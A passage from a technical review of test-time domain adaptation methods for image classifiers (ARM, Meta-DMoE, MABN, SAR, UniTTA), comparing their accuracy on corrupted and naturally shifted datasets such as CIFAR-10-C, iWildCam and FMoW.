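| ROID | 16.9 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 79.2 |
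| UnMIX-TNS | 24.5 | 32.8 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| UniTTA | 28.4 | 31.3 | 44.2 | 48.9 | 78.1 | 78.0 |

Mixing corruption types in the test data cut the gain from batch-norm adaptation on CIFAR-10-C from 22.5 to 9.3 points. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, it turned gains of 10.2 and 12.7 points into losses of less than 1 point. Many corruptions reduce image contrast and so share part of their shift, which may explain why some gain remained on CIFAR-10-C.

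These results make Rusak and colleagues' explanation plausible, since mixing domains alone can cancel a large gain. However, Rusak and colleagues did not show that adaptation would produce any gain on a single domain of RxRx1 or FMoW.

### ARM

Another approach is to train the network for adaptation from the start. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, introduced a family of such methods called ARM. Each training step rehearses what will happen in use:

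1. Choose one training domain and draw a batch of images from it.
2. Adapt the network to this batch without looking at the labels.
3. Classify the same images with the adapted network and compare the predictions with the labels.
4. Change the original network, and any parts that control the adaptation, so that the adapted network makes fewer errors.

In use, the network adapts to a batch from a new domain and then classifies it. The three variants differ in the second step:

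- ARM-BN normalizes each batch with its own statistics. Unlike ordinary batch-norm adaptation, it also trains on batches from one domain at a time.
- ARM-CML has a second network that turns each image into a short vector. The average of these vectors describes the batch, and the classifier receives it as an additional input.
- ARM-LL has a second network that computes a loss from the classifier's outputs. The classifier takes a gradient step on this learned loss, which replaces entropy.

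Zhang, Marklund and colleagues tested ARM on handwritten characters, treating each writer as a domain. The 35 test writers had supplied no training data. Some people write an "a" that looks like another person's "2". An ARM network classified one such "a" correctly when given 50 characters from the same writer, but not when given only two.

| Accuracy (%) | Handwriting, average | Handwriting, worst writer | CIFAR-10-C, average |
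|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Standard training with batch-norm adaptation | 81.1 | 66.9 | 79.4 |
| ARM-BN | 85.7 | 72.6 | 80.9 |

For CIFAR-10-C, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues trained on 56 corruptions and tested on 22 others. New batch normalization statistics alone provided 9.6 of the 11.1 points that ARM-BN gained there, but only 1.0 of the 5.6 points it gained on handwriting. A normally trained network therefore gained little from access to a single domain on handwriting, the natural shift. Training on separate domains mattered for the other ARM variants too. Shuffling the writers during training lowered the accuracy of ARM-CML from 85.7% to 81.5% and that of ARM-LL from 85.6% to 79.3%.

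### Meta-DMoE and MABN

*Meta-DMoE* (2022) first trains several networks, called experts, each on a different source domain. Given a few unlabelled images from a new domain, another trained network, the aggregator, combines the experts' outputs. The method then updates the main network's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the combined ones, and uses the updated network to classify the remaining images from the domain. As in ARM, training simulates the whole procedure, but Meta-DMoE scores the adapted network on different images from those used to adapt it. More training domains require more experts, which slows adaptation.

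MABN needs only one network and changes only the scale γ and shift β in its batch-norm layers. The first of its two training stages mixes all the training domains and teaches the network to classify images and to solve BYOL, the task of producing similar features for two altered copies of the same image. BYOL needs no labels, so it can later guide adaptation.

The second stage freezes the weights and the stored means and variances. It then repeatedly chooses a training domain and takes a trial step on a few of its images, without their labels:

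(γ′, β′) = (γ, β) − a · gradient of the BYOL loss on these images

Next, it tests the adapted values on other, labelled images from the same domain and corrects the starting values:

(γ, β) ← (γ, β) − b · gradient of the combined loss on the labelled images, computed with (γ′, β′)

Here a and b are learning rates, and the combined loss covers classification and BYOL. The correction favours starting values from which a BYOL step also improves classification. Without this stage, a BYOL step could make classification worse.

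At test time, MABN takes the trial step once for each new domain, using 12 images on iWildCam and 32 on the other datasets. It then classifies all the images from that domain with the adapted values.

| Method | iWildCam, accuracy (%) | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | RxRx1, accuracy (%) | FMoW, worst region (%) | FMoW, all regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.6 | 31.0 | 70.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 53.0 |
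| ARM-CML | 70.5 | 28.6 | 84.2 | 17.3 | 27.2 | 45.7 |
| ARM-BN | 70.3 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 31.2 | 24.6 | 42.0 |
| ARM-LL | 71.4 | 27.4 | 84.2 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 42.7 |
| Meta-DMoE | 77.2 | 34.0 | 91.4 | 29.8 | 35.4 | 52.5 |
| MABN | 78.4 | 38.3 | 92.4 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 53.2 |

The results for ARM-BN are the closest available test of whether batch-norm adaptation works on separate domains, and they are mixed. ARM-BN gained 1.3 points on RxRx1, which is more than the variation between training runs and consistent with what Rusak and colleagues suspected. On FMoW, it lost 11.0 points over all regions and 7.7 in the worst region, and it also did worse than standard training on iWildCam. One possible reason is that a single region or camera has an unusual mix of classes, which distorts the batch-norm statistics as label shift does. This problem hardly arises on RxRx1, where the experimental runs have nearly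 the same class proportions.

On Camelyon17, which has only one test hospital, special training brought little benefit. ARM-BN scored below the 89.9% that Zhang, Shen and colleagues achieved with plain batch-norm adaptation, and MABN scored only 1 point above their result for Tent with SGD.

MABN improved on standard training in every column. On FMoW, accuracy rose by 4.3 points in the worst region but by only 0.2 points over all regions, which is less than the variation between runs. On the full DomainNet, MABN averaged 45.5% over the six styles, compared with 44.2% for Meta-DMoE and 35.5% for ARM. That comparison has no score for standard training, so it does not show whether any of the three methods was better than no adaptation.

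### Giving a camera another camera's parameters

MABN could beat standard training just because its training produces a better network, even if it learns nothing about individual domains. *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* tests this with a control on iWildCam in which each test camera received the scale and shift parameters adapted to another camera.

| Scale and shift parameters | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
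|---|---|---|
| Starting values, no adaptation | 74.7 | 36.8 |
| Adapted to another camera | 72.4 | 33.3 |
| Adapted to the same camera | 78.4 | 38.3 |

The adapted parameters evidently contain information about a particular camera, since they raised accuracy by 3.7 points on images from that camera and lowered it by 2.3 points on images from a different one. Online adaptation could do harm in the same way in a mixed stream, where the model classifies images from some cameras with parameters fitted to others.

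However, adaptation accounts for a minority of MABN's total gain. In the same paper, standard training reached a macro F1 of 31.3, adding the BYOL task raised it to 33.2, and the second training stage raised it to 36.8. Adapting to each camera added another 1.5 points, so 5.5 of the 7.0 points gained came before the network received any images from the test cameras. For accuracy, 6.0 of the 9.7 points gained came before adaptation.

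The paper also combined MABN with Tent, applying Tent to each camera after MABN had adapted to it. When both methods changed only the scale and shift, Tent raised macro F1 from 38.3 to 38.9. When both also used new means and variances, Tent lowered it from 36.8 to 31.9. Mixed cameras can't be the only reason for Tent's losses on iWildCam, because here Tent adapted to one camera at a time and still lost almost 5 points.

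These results support the broader idea that different domains need different parameters. They are much weaker evidence that shuffling caused the failures Rusak and colleagues reported in networks with standard training, because MABN simultaneously changed the training, the adaptation loss and how the statistics are handled. Showing that the order of the images matters would require running the same MABN network on both shuffled and separate domains.

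### Methods for mixed streams

MABN requires test images to be grouped by domain. This is easy for camera traps and hospitals, which can record the source of each image, but a public website may receive photographs from thousands of unknown cameras. Several methods are therefore designed to adapt without this grouping.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recommend group or layer normalization instead of batch normalization, so that other domains in the batch cannot distort an image's statistics. This does not protect the entropy step, which still updates parameters that all the domains share. Their method, SAR, adds three safeguards:

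- It ignores images whose predictions have an entropy above 40% of the maximum, or 2.76 for 1,000 classes.
- It finds the small change in the parameters that would raise the entropy most, and computes the gradient at that point. This favours parameter values at which a small disturbance does little damage.
- It restores the original parameters if the average entropy becomes extremely low, which is a sign that the network has collapsed to one class.

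Niu and colleagues tested it on a random mixture of 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Accuracy (%) | Source model | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0 | 2.3 | 26.8 | not reported |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | 29.9 | 16.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 |

Tent failed with all three networks, including the two that don't use batch statistics. The mixture contains 750,000 images, or about 11,700 batches of 64, so wrong updates had many batches over which to accumulate. At medium severity, however, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%, close to SAR's 70.7%, so a mixed stream alone is not enough to make entropy minimization fail. EATA also improved the accuracy of the network with batch normalization, but it needs about 2,000 images that resemble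 the training data, which strict test-time adaptation does not allow.

UniTTA instead tries to sort the images into domains. It compares each image's mean and variance at one chosen layer with those of every domain found so far. For a single channel with equal variances, the distance is the squared difference between the means divided by the variance. Suppose the variance is 4, the training mean is 10, and UniTTA has found domains with means of 13 and 20. An image with a mean of 14 is at distances of 0.25 and 9 from these domains, so it joins the first. An image with a mean of 9 is closer to the training mean (0.25) than to either domain (4 and 30.25), so it starts a new domain.

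In the comparison by Du and colleagues, this made UniTTA less sensitive to mixing than the other methods in the table. Mixing domains raised its error by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.7 on CIFAR-100-C, but did not raise it on ImageNet-C. Lower sensitivity did not always mean better predictions, however. On mixed CIFAR-100-C, UniTTA's error was 2.5 points higher than the source model's, while the error of ROID, which does not sort images into domains, was 9.6 points lower.

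Niu et al. and Du et al. made these comparisons on corrupted images, so the results don't show how well the methods would handle a mixture of hospitals, cameras or world regions. SAR's small gain on Office-Home came from a test with one style at a time. The DomainNet test in *Ramen* did mix natural domains, and Tent slightly improved CLIP in that test.
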